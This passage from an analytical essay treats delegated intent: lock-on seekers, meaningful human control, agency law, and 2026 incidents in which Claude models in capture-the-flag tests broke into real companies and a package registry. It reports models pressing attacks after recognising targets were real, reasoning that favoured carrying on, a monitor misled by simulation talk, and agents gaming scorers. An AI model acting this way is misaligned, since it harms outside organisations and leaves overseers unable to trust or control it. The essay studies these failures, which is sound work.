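The incident doesn't quite fit the side-by-side test either, because an agent with an impossible task had no true object to choose, only the substitute. An honest executor would have reported that it had found no solution, and a principal would surely have preferred that. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the choice. This gives some support to the critic who separated understanding from motivation.

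Not every agent was simply maximising its own score. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. Some of these agents had little to lose, since they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But the investigators also describe a general inclination to help other agents, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. It is therefore fair to say that the group was working towards a high score, but doubtful that wanting one was what motivated each agent.

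### Following a score and raising it

A tracker only follows a score, because it can only choose among patches already in the image. A heat-seeking missile, for example, may chase a flare that someone else has dropped, but it can't light one itself. An agent can act to raise the score by changing the object, the scoring program or the evidence that reaches the program, and it can choose an action *because* of the score it expects.

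The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A seeker changes its camera image by moving, and a tracker that updates its template can improve its own score. But neither compares possible actions by the score each would bring. The improvement is a side effect of a rule that would run the same way if the score fell.

Some learned agents are closer to trackers in this respect. The CoinRun agent pursued the end of the level, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it represented the reward. An agent can deliberately raise a score only if it has some idea of what produces that score. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned about the scorer at length, and o3 cheated mostly where it could read the scoring code.

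The difference changes the wider-search calculation. For a tracker, the number of false matches depends on the scene, but an agent can add more by writing a program that does nothing except pass the tests, or by editing the tests. The 1% in the calculation then depends partly on how capable the agent is and how long it keeps trying, rather than only on the criterion.

It also makes the side-by-side test harder to run. The tester knows what the substitute is when she supplies it to a tracker, but she may have to discover from an agent's finished work that there was one. The agent may also have altered the records she would use to check.

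## How much of the intent is handed over

Suppose the operator boxes the right truck and the tracker follows it without drifting or switching to a lookalike. This involves no reference failure or proxy substitution. The machine can still do something she would have forbidden, because the tracker received only the truck's image and not her reason for choosing it.

### One order, part by part

An operator tells an executor to "stop that truck before it reaches the bridge, unless it proves to be an ambulance". The intent behind this order has four parts. The referent is the truck. The purpose is what the operator hopes to achieve by stopping it, perhaps keeping the bridge usable for people leaving the town. The limits restrict what the executor may do, and here it must act before the truck reaches the bridge. The stopping conditions are the facts that should make the executor give up, and the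 only one stated here is that the truck is an ambulance.

The operator's words leave out much of this intent. The phrase about the bridge only hints at the purpose. If asked, she would probably add more limits, such as keeping clear of the house behind the barn, and stopping conditions, such as the truck turning back. She couldn't list them all in advance, but a sensible human subordinate wouldn't need her to.

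Now she puts the order through a lock-on.

| Part of the intent | What the lock carries | While the link lasts | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent: that truck | A stored description of how the truck looks | She can check that the box is still on it | The stored description |
| Purpose: probably to keep the bridge usable | Nothing | She can call the machine off if stopping the truck no longer helps | Nothing |
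| Limits: before the bridge | Nothing | She can watch how close the truck is to the bridge | Nothing, unless somebody set a boundary beforehand |
| Stopping conditions: unless it is an ambulance | Nothing | She can look for markings and call the machine off | Nothing |

While the link works, a small drone can access three of the four parts of the intent only through its operator. When the link fails, what she knows no longer affects what the drone does. The tracking software that takes over therefore preserves only the referent, just before the drone does something irreversible.

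The truck might turn round 200 metres short of the bridge, drive on to it, or show a red cross as it comes out from behind a wall. Any of these would matter greatly to the operator but could happen without lowering the tracker's match score.

### The argument and its premises

The example suggests a general argument. Its steps are familiar from work on delegation and control, but nobody seems to have published it in quite this form.

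1. An act that an executor carries out for a principal has her authority only if it falls within her intent.
2. A lock carries only the referent.
3. After the handoff, the purpose, the limits or the stopping conditions can decide whether the act falls within her intent.
4. So an executor can follow the handoff faithfully and still act outside the intent, without the principal's authority.

The first premise is stricter than the law. In the common law of agency, roughly, an agent has actual authority to act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants her to. A wish the principal kept to herself doesn't count. This rule is sensible between people, because otherwise a principal could disown anything that turned out badly by saying she had never intended it. The premise should be similarly restricted to conditions the principal had in mind at the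 handoff, or would have accepted if someone had raised them then. The ambulance exception easily qualifies because it was part of the principal's order. It is harder to be sure about conditions nobody mentioned.

An operator can know what the machine will ignore, and accept the resulting risk, without authorising whatever it then does. Similarly, a driver accepts some risk of a collision without planning to have one. If the machine hits an ambulance, the operator still has to answer for having used a machine that couldn't apply her condition, even though she didn't delegate hitting an ambulance.

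The second premise is true of a bare lock, and may even overstate what the lock passes on, because the stored description may not pick out the truck reliably. But it is false of many complete systems, because a designer can add a boundary that the machine will not cross, or software that recognises certain markings, and these would carry some of the limits and stopping conditions. The argument therefore also has to assume that nothing else in the system supplies the missing parts, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

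The third premise is hard to deny because it requires only that the other parts *can* become decisive. How often they do depends on the task and how long it lasts. The conclusion doesn't specify a frequency either, so it could hold even if nearly every handoff turned out as the principal wanted.

### Whether design and doctrine fill the gap

Armed forces have rules about where and when to use weapons, and engineers build in safeguards, so the decision to release a weapon doesn't rest only on a box on a screen. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses an argument of this kind by Roorda, who held that NATO's targeting procedures can keep even autonomous weapons under human control. In Roorda's view, commanders who follow the procedures will use such weapons only where the weapons behave as the commanders intend, and commanders who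 use them elsewhere are clearly at fault.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control an act without being close to it in space or time. They object to Roorda's assumption that existing procedures will be enough. A procedure can require a general to make judgements that she isn't able to make. She would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

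Design and doctrine seem to work best for conditions that are the same every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the civilian example of automated cars that can't deal safely with pedestrians or cyclists, so a city gives them separate lanes. A commander could also close a road to civilian traffic. But the ambulance exception came from one operator's doubt about one truck. Recognition software might handle it, but only by looking for a proxy such as a painted cross, which a makeshift ambulance might not have. Another operator might add "unless it stops at the school", an exception no engineer has provided for. The objection therefore narrows the conclusion to conditions that no standing rule or built-in safeguard covers.

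*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is difficult to settle everything beforehand. When people exercise control before a moral problem arises, they have time to think but little information about the situation they will face. Real-time control gives them more information but less time to think. The paper recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments, which are impossible if the link is lost.

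They also suggest that a guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because people made the decision before launch and the torpedo only carries it out. They find this harder to say of a naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain type of ship by its sound, or of an unmanned vessel that acts against whatever it classifies as a threat. A lock-on seeker is close to the torpedo, but its operator decided to stop the truck unless it was an ambulance, and the seeker carries out that decision without the exception.

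### Seconds of flight

Many locks last only a few seconds, which leaves little time for anything to change. If events that would change the operator's mind happen at random once every 30 minutes on average (an invented rate), the chance of at least one within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/30). That is about 0.6% for a ten-second dive, 49% for a 20-minute flight, and 98% for a two-hour task. The objection that little can change is therefore strong for the last few seconds of a missile's flight, but weak for a munition that circles over an area or an AI agent that works for an afternoon.

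The calculation covers changes in the world, but the ambulance exception is about a discovery. If the truck is an ambulance, it was already one when the operator boxed it, though this may only become visible during the flight. The drone's camera gets a better view as it approaches, so the evidence may be best just when the link is most likely to fail.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that when circumstances change between launch and impact, people have usually accepted the resulting harm as terrible but not immoral, provided the person who fired acted to the best of her ability and knowledge. That seems right about blame. Devitt then imagines a child walking into a building after the launch, and thinks it would seem just for the projectile to abort by itself. The person who fired would be equally blameless whether or not it aborted,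 but she would get what she wanted only if it did.

### Whether a narrow executor is safer

A seeker can't decide that attacking a different vehicle would serve its operator better. An executor that interprets its task can make that kind of mistake, as the crew over Kunduz did when they looked for a building that fit a description. So one might prefer a machine that is given only the target, because it has nothing to reinterpret.

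This is a strong argument for predictability. An operator who knows that a machine ignores ambulances can keep it away from hospitals, but she may not know how a more flexible executor will interpret her order. The narrow machine also departs from her intent, however, when it carries on in situations where she would have wanted it to stop. Which kind of executor departs from it more often is an empirical question. A narrow one should do better where conditions rarely change and the principal can choose the setting, and worse where tasks are long and surprises are common.

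### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments have responded to such worries by demanding meaningful human control over weapons. Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists some reasons: operators often have too little information and too little time, and they tend to accept whatever an automated system presents.

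Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built a more exact account from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go out, so the process doesn't respond to that reason. Someone who acts because of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that isn't her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to processes that include machines, which gives them two conditions.

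They call the first *tracking*. The system, including the people who operate it, must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and consider what would have happened if things had been different. Their example is a program that appeared to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

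By this test, a lock-on tracks the target but not the operator's reasons. The seeker would have turned left if the truck had, so it tracks the truck. But it would have behaved the same way if the truck had been an ambulance, so it does not track the operator's reason for sparing an ambulance. Engineers use "track" for following a target, while philosophers use it for responding to reasons. These abilities are unrelated, and a machine can be excellent at the first without being capable of the second.

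A weapon can meet the tracking condition even when its operator's reasons are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for a deliberate unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under her control because it responds to everything she wants it to respond to. By the same logic, a seeker could satisfy the condition for an operator who doesn't care about ambulances and fail it for one who does.

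Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the system must instead track normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an act whether or not they motivate anyone. The callous operator's seeker would then seem to fail as well. Veluwenkamp's version seems the better test of whether a weapon is acceptable, since otherwise an operator could bring her weapon under control by caring less. The central argument, however, concerns authority, so it depends on what the principal actually wanted.

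The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier moment, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a system's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Nobody then satisfies the condition, although each group satisfies half of it. The personnel who reportedly expected software to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may have overestimated it too.

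A lock-on does rather well on tracing, because the seeker is simple enough for an operator to learn what it ignores, and she knows that people will ask her about the result. She can therefore understand the machine and answer for it, even though the machine can't respond to the reason she would give.

### Near and distant reasons

Later work divides the reasons that a system might track. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the tracking condition to cars that can drive themselves or let a person drive. It distinguishes "proximal" reasons, which are close to a particular action, from "distal" ones, which are further away. This distinction explains how such a car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of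 Partially Automated Driving* (2024) arranges a driver's reasons in four levels: operational ones such as steering, tactical ones such as overtaking, strategic ones such as going home, and moral ones such as respecting regulations.

A seeker is an extreme case. Many times a second, it responds to the most immediate reason to adjust its course, such as the target match being slightly left of centre, but it never responds to the operator's reason for wanting the truck stopped.

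An AI agent can respond to much more than that and still show the same gap. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Each week it declines some meetings, always for a good reason, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. The leader cares a great deal about supervising her students and would reject this pattern as soon as she saw it, but no single refusal would alert her to it.

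Baum and colleagues point out that a human assistant would pick up much of this through shared training and conversation. They think neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the principal has to write down her more distant reasons beforehand, in what they call a normative agenda. It contains purposes, boundaries on what the agent may do, considerations for cases the rules don't settle, and triggers for handing a decision back to a person. Three of these correspond roughly to purpose, limits and stopping conditions. The considerations are a useful addition because they guide the agent in cases nobody foresaw. Baum and colleagues don't expect the agenda to be complete, and want the principal to revise it after seeing what the agent has done.

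They also distinguish four ways this can fail, which fit the truck quite well. The operator may never think of ambulances (specification failure). She may think of them but have no way to tell the machine about the exception (translation failure). The machine may have the exception but not act on it (compliance failure). Or nobody may compare the record with the order afterwards (inspection failure). Because a bare lock conveys only the referent, it guarantees a translation failure for every other part of the intent.

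Baum and colleagues hold the system's provider answerable when a principal has done her part but the translation fails. But if an operator knows that her exception can't reach the machine, the fault isn't only the provider's. Baum and colleagues also hold that people should put off using a system they can't properly oversee, and that principle seems the better guide here.

### Command instead of control

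Some military researchers think control is the wrong thing to ask for. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed that people authorise a machine's actions ahead of time in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. The people responsible would prepare the directive slowly, with expert advice and simulations, for operations too fast or too slow for anyone to supervise as they happen.

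Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, base their version on mission command, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, sets constraints, and leaves most of the method to them. Mission command is nearly the reverse of a lock-on, which fixes the method and the object and leaves out the purpose.

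Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3%, and carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends the commander a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. She receives the news partway through and approves.

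Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and a good human driver might well have done the same. The order didn't cover what the vehicle should do if it couldn't reach her, and both waiting and driving on would have delayed help for the casualty. But her approval can't have authorised the turn, because the vehicle had already made it. If she had known of an enemy patrol on the detour, her refusal would have come too late. Unlike the seeker, which keeps the referent but loses the purpose when its link fails, this vehicle kept the purpose and overrode a limit. For a munition, unlike an ambulance, doing nothing is usually the less harmful choice, so an interpretation that is sensible for one could be disastrous for the other.

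The evidence that machines can work from a commander's intent is still thin. Bunker assessed the question in 2020 and answered "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues change this to "yes", but they rely heavily on the vignette, in which the vehicle interprets the order well because they wrote the scenario that way. They acknowledge that someone would first have to put the intent into a form the machine can act on. They also note that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, while the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

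Hepworth and colleagues disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than their terms suggest. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by someone who is able to intervene, which jamming can easily defeat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required such oversight. A machine that acted on its commander's intent would be tracking her distant reasons, so command by intent seems to be one way to meet their first condition. Diplomats seem to have moved in a similar direction. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

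### A formation that scatters

Tan describes a case in which even what counts as the target depends on the rest of the commander's intent. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The formation probably counted as a specific target group under the Pentagon's directive when the commander chose it. Tan asks whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement.

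The commander's words could refer to the formation or to the individual tanks. If she meant the formation, the swarm should report that it found nothing, because the formation no longer exists. If she meant the tanks, they all still exist, but the swarm may be unable to tell them from others of the same model. After 20 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres, and any other tank in that area is a possible false match.

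Her purpose would help decide between the two. If she wanted to break up an attack that was about to begin, the tanks' scattering has already achieved that. If she wanted to reduce the enemy's stock of tanks, they are as good a target as before. Even then, a limit may stop the swarm, because she judged the danger to civilians when the tanks were together, and some may now be parked between houses. A swarm that carries only a description of the formation has none of this information.

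Tan asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a target group must be. A clearer definition would help commanders, but it would have to be the same for every operation, and the right answer here depends on why this commander chose these tanks as targets.

### The wrong person

Criminal lawyers have long distinguished two ways of killing the wrong person. In *error in persona*, the killer hits the person he aims at but has mistaken who it is. German courts generally treat this as an ordinary intentional killing, since he meant to kill that human being and did. In *aberratio ictus*, or a blow that goes astray, he aims at one person and hits another. German courts usually treat this as an attempt on the person he aimed at, together with a negligent killing of the one he hit. English law treats both cases as murder, through the doctrine of transferred malice.

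An operator who puts the tracking box around the wrong truck because she believes it is the one from the depot has mistaken the target's identity. If the tracker switches to a lookalike after the handoff, the error is more like a blow that misses its intended victim and hits someone else. The comparison applies only to the structure of these criminal-law doctrines, because different law governs killing in war.

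The distinction between a mistake of identity and a blow that went astray is harder to apply when one person acts for another. In a Prussian case decided in 1859, Rosahl had promised Rose money to kill a carpenter. Rose waited in the dusk, mistook a youth for the carpenter and killed him. Rose plainly made a mistake of identity, but for Rosahl, who had never aimed at the youth, the killing looks more like a blow that went astray, with Rose in the place of the bullet. The court nevertheless convicted Rosahl of inciting murder. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1990, reasoning that ordinary experience could have led the instigator to expect such a mix-up. Some scholars still think the instigator's case should be treated as a blow that went astray.

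The executor can therefore succeed by its own measure while missing what the principal intended, as when a seeker reaches the lookalike with a perfect match score. The 1990 court's reasoning also suggests asking an operator whether she could have foreseen the mix-up from the information she gave the machine.

Neither doctrine covers the ambulance, because both concern which object was harmed, while the operator's exception concerned what kind of vehicle it was. She aimed at that truck, and the machine hit it without anyone confusing it with another. To decide whether she was at fault, a court would probably have to consider what she knew about the machine when she released it and whether she had any way to call it back.

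## A test case from 2026: AI agents that attacked real companies in place of fictional ones

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude language models set out to attack fictional companies in a test but broke into real organisations. They resemble the case of the wrong truck more closely than most AI failures do, because each model started with a definite target. They are also unusually well documented, because Anthropic kept the models' written reasoning and its researchers later replayed parts of the runs with small changes to see what would have made the models stop.

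### A false statement in place of a limit

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude got into real systems in six of them. Four of those six runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

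All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. In this kind of exercise, the model reads a fictional scenario and has to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag, from another machine on the network. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

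The prompts therefore gave the agents a target and a result to achieve, but hardly any limits. Their writers presumably saw no need to forbid attacks on outsiders, since a sealed network would have prevented them. But the network turned out to be open, and nothing in the instructions ruled out such attacks.

### A company with the same name

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes one of the four runs in detail. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. The model attacked the correct simulated machine for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It broke in, downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

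The other three runs reached the same business. In all four, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Here the referent changed after designation. The model began with the right target and moved to another with the same name. The designation was determinate, even though the prompt didn't list the permitted machines. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had left open whether a real business counted. They had given the name to an invented company, so a real business that happened to share it was not the referent.

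The intent conveyed to the model did not limit which systems it could attack. The model therefore seems to have relied on whether the name matched and whether it could reach the site from the exercise network, and the real company met both conditions.

### A registry mistaken for a copy

Claude Mythos 5 kept a fictional company as its target throughout. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, and wait for the company's simulated systems to install it. It treated PyPI as a simulated copy, but the registry was real.

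Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that firm's database.

Early in the run, the model had considered that the registry might be real. It wrote that publishing there would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it went on to conclude that it was in a simulation after all. It didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them. When the scanners installed its package, the model assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

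The person who wrote the prompt had designated the fictional company well enough. The model introduced the wrong referent through its own designation when it chose a registry for its plan, and that designation was wrong from the start. The package also had no particular target and would run on whatever installed it, much as an attributive description applies to whoever fits it. When the model published the package, it did not know that the security firm existed.

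The prompt again lacked a limit, this time on the means the model could use. But the model's reasoning had already included a suitable limit, so the missing instruction can't be the whole explanation.

### A target that disappeared

The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. It was working on its assigned machine when the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours, as configured. After that, the model could not reach anything that fit the designation.

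The model searched for its target and got onto the internet. It tested at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, assumed that neighbouring machines had been set up for other contestants, and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

The true object was missing, unlike in the wider-search calculation, so any match among the 9,000 would have been false, however strict the criterion. As at Kunduz, the executor first had no target and then chose a wrong one on its own.

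The model had no stopping condition for the loss of its target. Anthropic's researchers tested this by replaying the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that the machine was gone. When they started the replays from a later point in the run, where the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

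A fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search missed, shows the same gap more clearly. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this, and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried seven more times and, between attempts, broke into a third party's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise. A seeker with a strict threshold would also have given up, but the people running the test had left the model no working way to stop.

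### Referent, belief or limits

An attack on the wrong company can look the same whether the model has lost track of its assigned target, is wrong about its situation, or lacks information about what its principal has ruled out.

The replays help distinguish these explanations. The researchers restarted a model at a chosen point in the record, changed something it had read, and counted how often it still went ahead with the attack. Evidence that the systems are real should stop the attack if a false belief explains it, and stating the limit should stop it if a missing limit does.

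| Model | Evidence that the systems were real | A statement of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Little effect: it acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% when nothing was changed | 23% after a notice on the company's system barring access, and 0% after a note from the operator |
| Mythos 5 | Hints had no clear effect, but an unmistakable statement always stopped the original upload plan | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
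| Research model | It stopped in 5.5% of replays after seeing the real company's name, and in all of them when researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real | Reminders also lost force with distance |

Missing limits seem to best explain what Opus 4.7 did. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, so it didn't need to learn that. It also said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation.

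But a model that stops when told of a limit may already have been able to work it out. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised the attack, and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, it always answered that it had no permission. This is a leading question, and Anthropic warns that the wording of such questions changes the answers, but the model apparently had enough information to reach the right conclusion. In replays of the key moments, questions of ownership or permission came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

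Mythos 5 is more troubling, because a false belief that its targets were fictional seems to explain less of its behavior than it first did. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only about 1% of them.

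The model's actions also did not follow what it said about the evidence. Just before it committed to the upload, hints that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the hints. When the researchers paused the original record shortly after that commitment and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged them in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. Its belief that everything was simulated seems to have grown stronger after it chose its plan, which is the wrong order if the belief was the reason for the plan.

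In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. The researchers asked why it was going ahead when it had said it wouldn't attack a real target. It replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%.

The model dropped its original plan when it saw an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry the plan out. Its view of the situation therefore made some difference, but it behaved as if it had to be certain that the systems were real before it would stop. A careful person would have wanted to be nearly certain that they were not real before publishing anything.

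The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools produced some indication that the environment was real. Their output can include made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It isn't enough to conclude that the model secretly knew the environment was real.

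The third model is closer to the simple case of a false belief, since it stopped every time its reasoning contained a statement that the situation was real. But it also read the evidence selectively. Of its findings from testing the internet, a separate copy of the model judged 66% to be evidence that the internet was real, while the model had labelled only 31% that way.

All these replays start partway through a run, after the model has committed to a course of action. Separating the explanations properly would require new runs from the beginning, each with one change to the prompt: a true statement about internet access, a list of permitted machines, or a working way to quit.

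Anthropic's later simulations are some evidence against its suggestion in July that a clear account of what was in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. The simulations gave models a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the *stated* scope. Mythos 5 still took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The simulations have a serious weakness, though, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was simulated.

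### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model through the test. An alignment failure would be a fault in the model's dispositions that makes it act in ways its developers don't want even when the harness works.

Good arguments supported the July view. Anthropic had told the models something false about their surroundings. Security tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that a model has left the test. The exercise required an attack, and no model pursued a goal of its own. If the network had been sealed, the models would not have broken into any of the real organisations.

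These arguments are more convincing for the first steps onto the internet than for what followed. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. To register an account, Mythos 5 tried many email providers and looked for a phone number and the money to pay for one. Even in July, Anthropic thought this fell short of how the model should behave, whatever the model believed.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation and identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

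One of its own monitoring systems made a similar mistake. The monitor, another language model that looks for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation. When researchers removed that reasoning, it flagged about half.

Critics have focused on what Anthropic told lawmakers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin notes that the company later walked this back.

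Part of that sentence is still literally true after the September findings, since the researchers still found no goals beyond the assigned task. But it implies that the models themselves were sound. The contrast between misconfiguration and misaligned goals leaves out the possibility that a model has exactly the goal it was given and is still badly misaligned in what it will do to reach it.

This kind of behaviour also occurred without the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

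The training history makes the two labels harder to separate. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of some training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Such tasks teach a model what to do when its target is missing. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without, and released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable. It had also worried, on weak evidence, that the tasks made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

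The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they carried on. The September account is much better supported on that question.

### Comparing the models

Anthropic warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence. Anthropic still noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped on its own, and said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately.

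The replays show why the warning was needed. When the research model was replayed from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. If the decisions are strongly correlated, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, one good outcome is weak evidence of how the model would usually behave.

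Putting different models in the same position gives a better comparison. In the simulated capture-the-flag task, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7, an older model, did so in 22%. When researchers put Opus 5 at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, it almost always went ahead with the attack. The newer models do better than Mythos 5 on most of these measures, but improvement across models has not been steady.

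### What outsiders have checked

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people read it. Its September revision went against that interest, which is some reason to trust it. The company also published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so others can check its interpretation of the most serious case.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It doesn't appear to have published its findings by early November. Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the Risk Report. Anthropic could veto its publication but redacted nothing. A longer METR report of 5 November covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research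 and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic also made smaller corrections to its account on 10 September. It said the malicious package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and that the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several.

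In September, Anthropic had also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. It later disclosed other cases that it considers less serious. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article citing Bloomberg, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder through a police website, and Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

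## What experiments show about objectives given to AI agents

Anthropic's researchers had to work backwards from unplanned incidents. In a controlled experiment, researchers set the objective themselves, so they know exactly which instruction the agent received and can change one thing at a time.

### Drift in a simulated stock market

Goal drift is an AI agent's gradual departure from the objective in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, seem to have been the first to measure it systematically. Each of their agents managed a portfolio for an invented investment firm. Its system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives first, gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served this goal and others served a competing one, such as profit. The researchers could therefore use the agent's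 purchases, rather than its statements about its aims, to tell which goal it was following.

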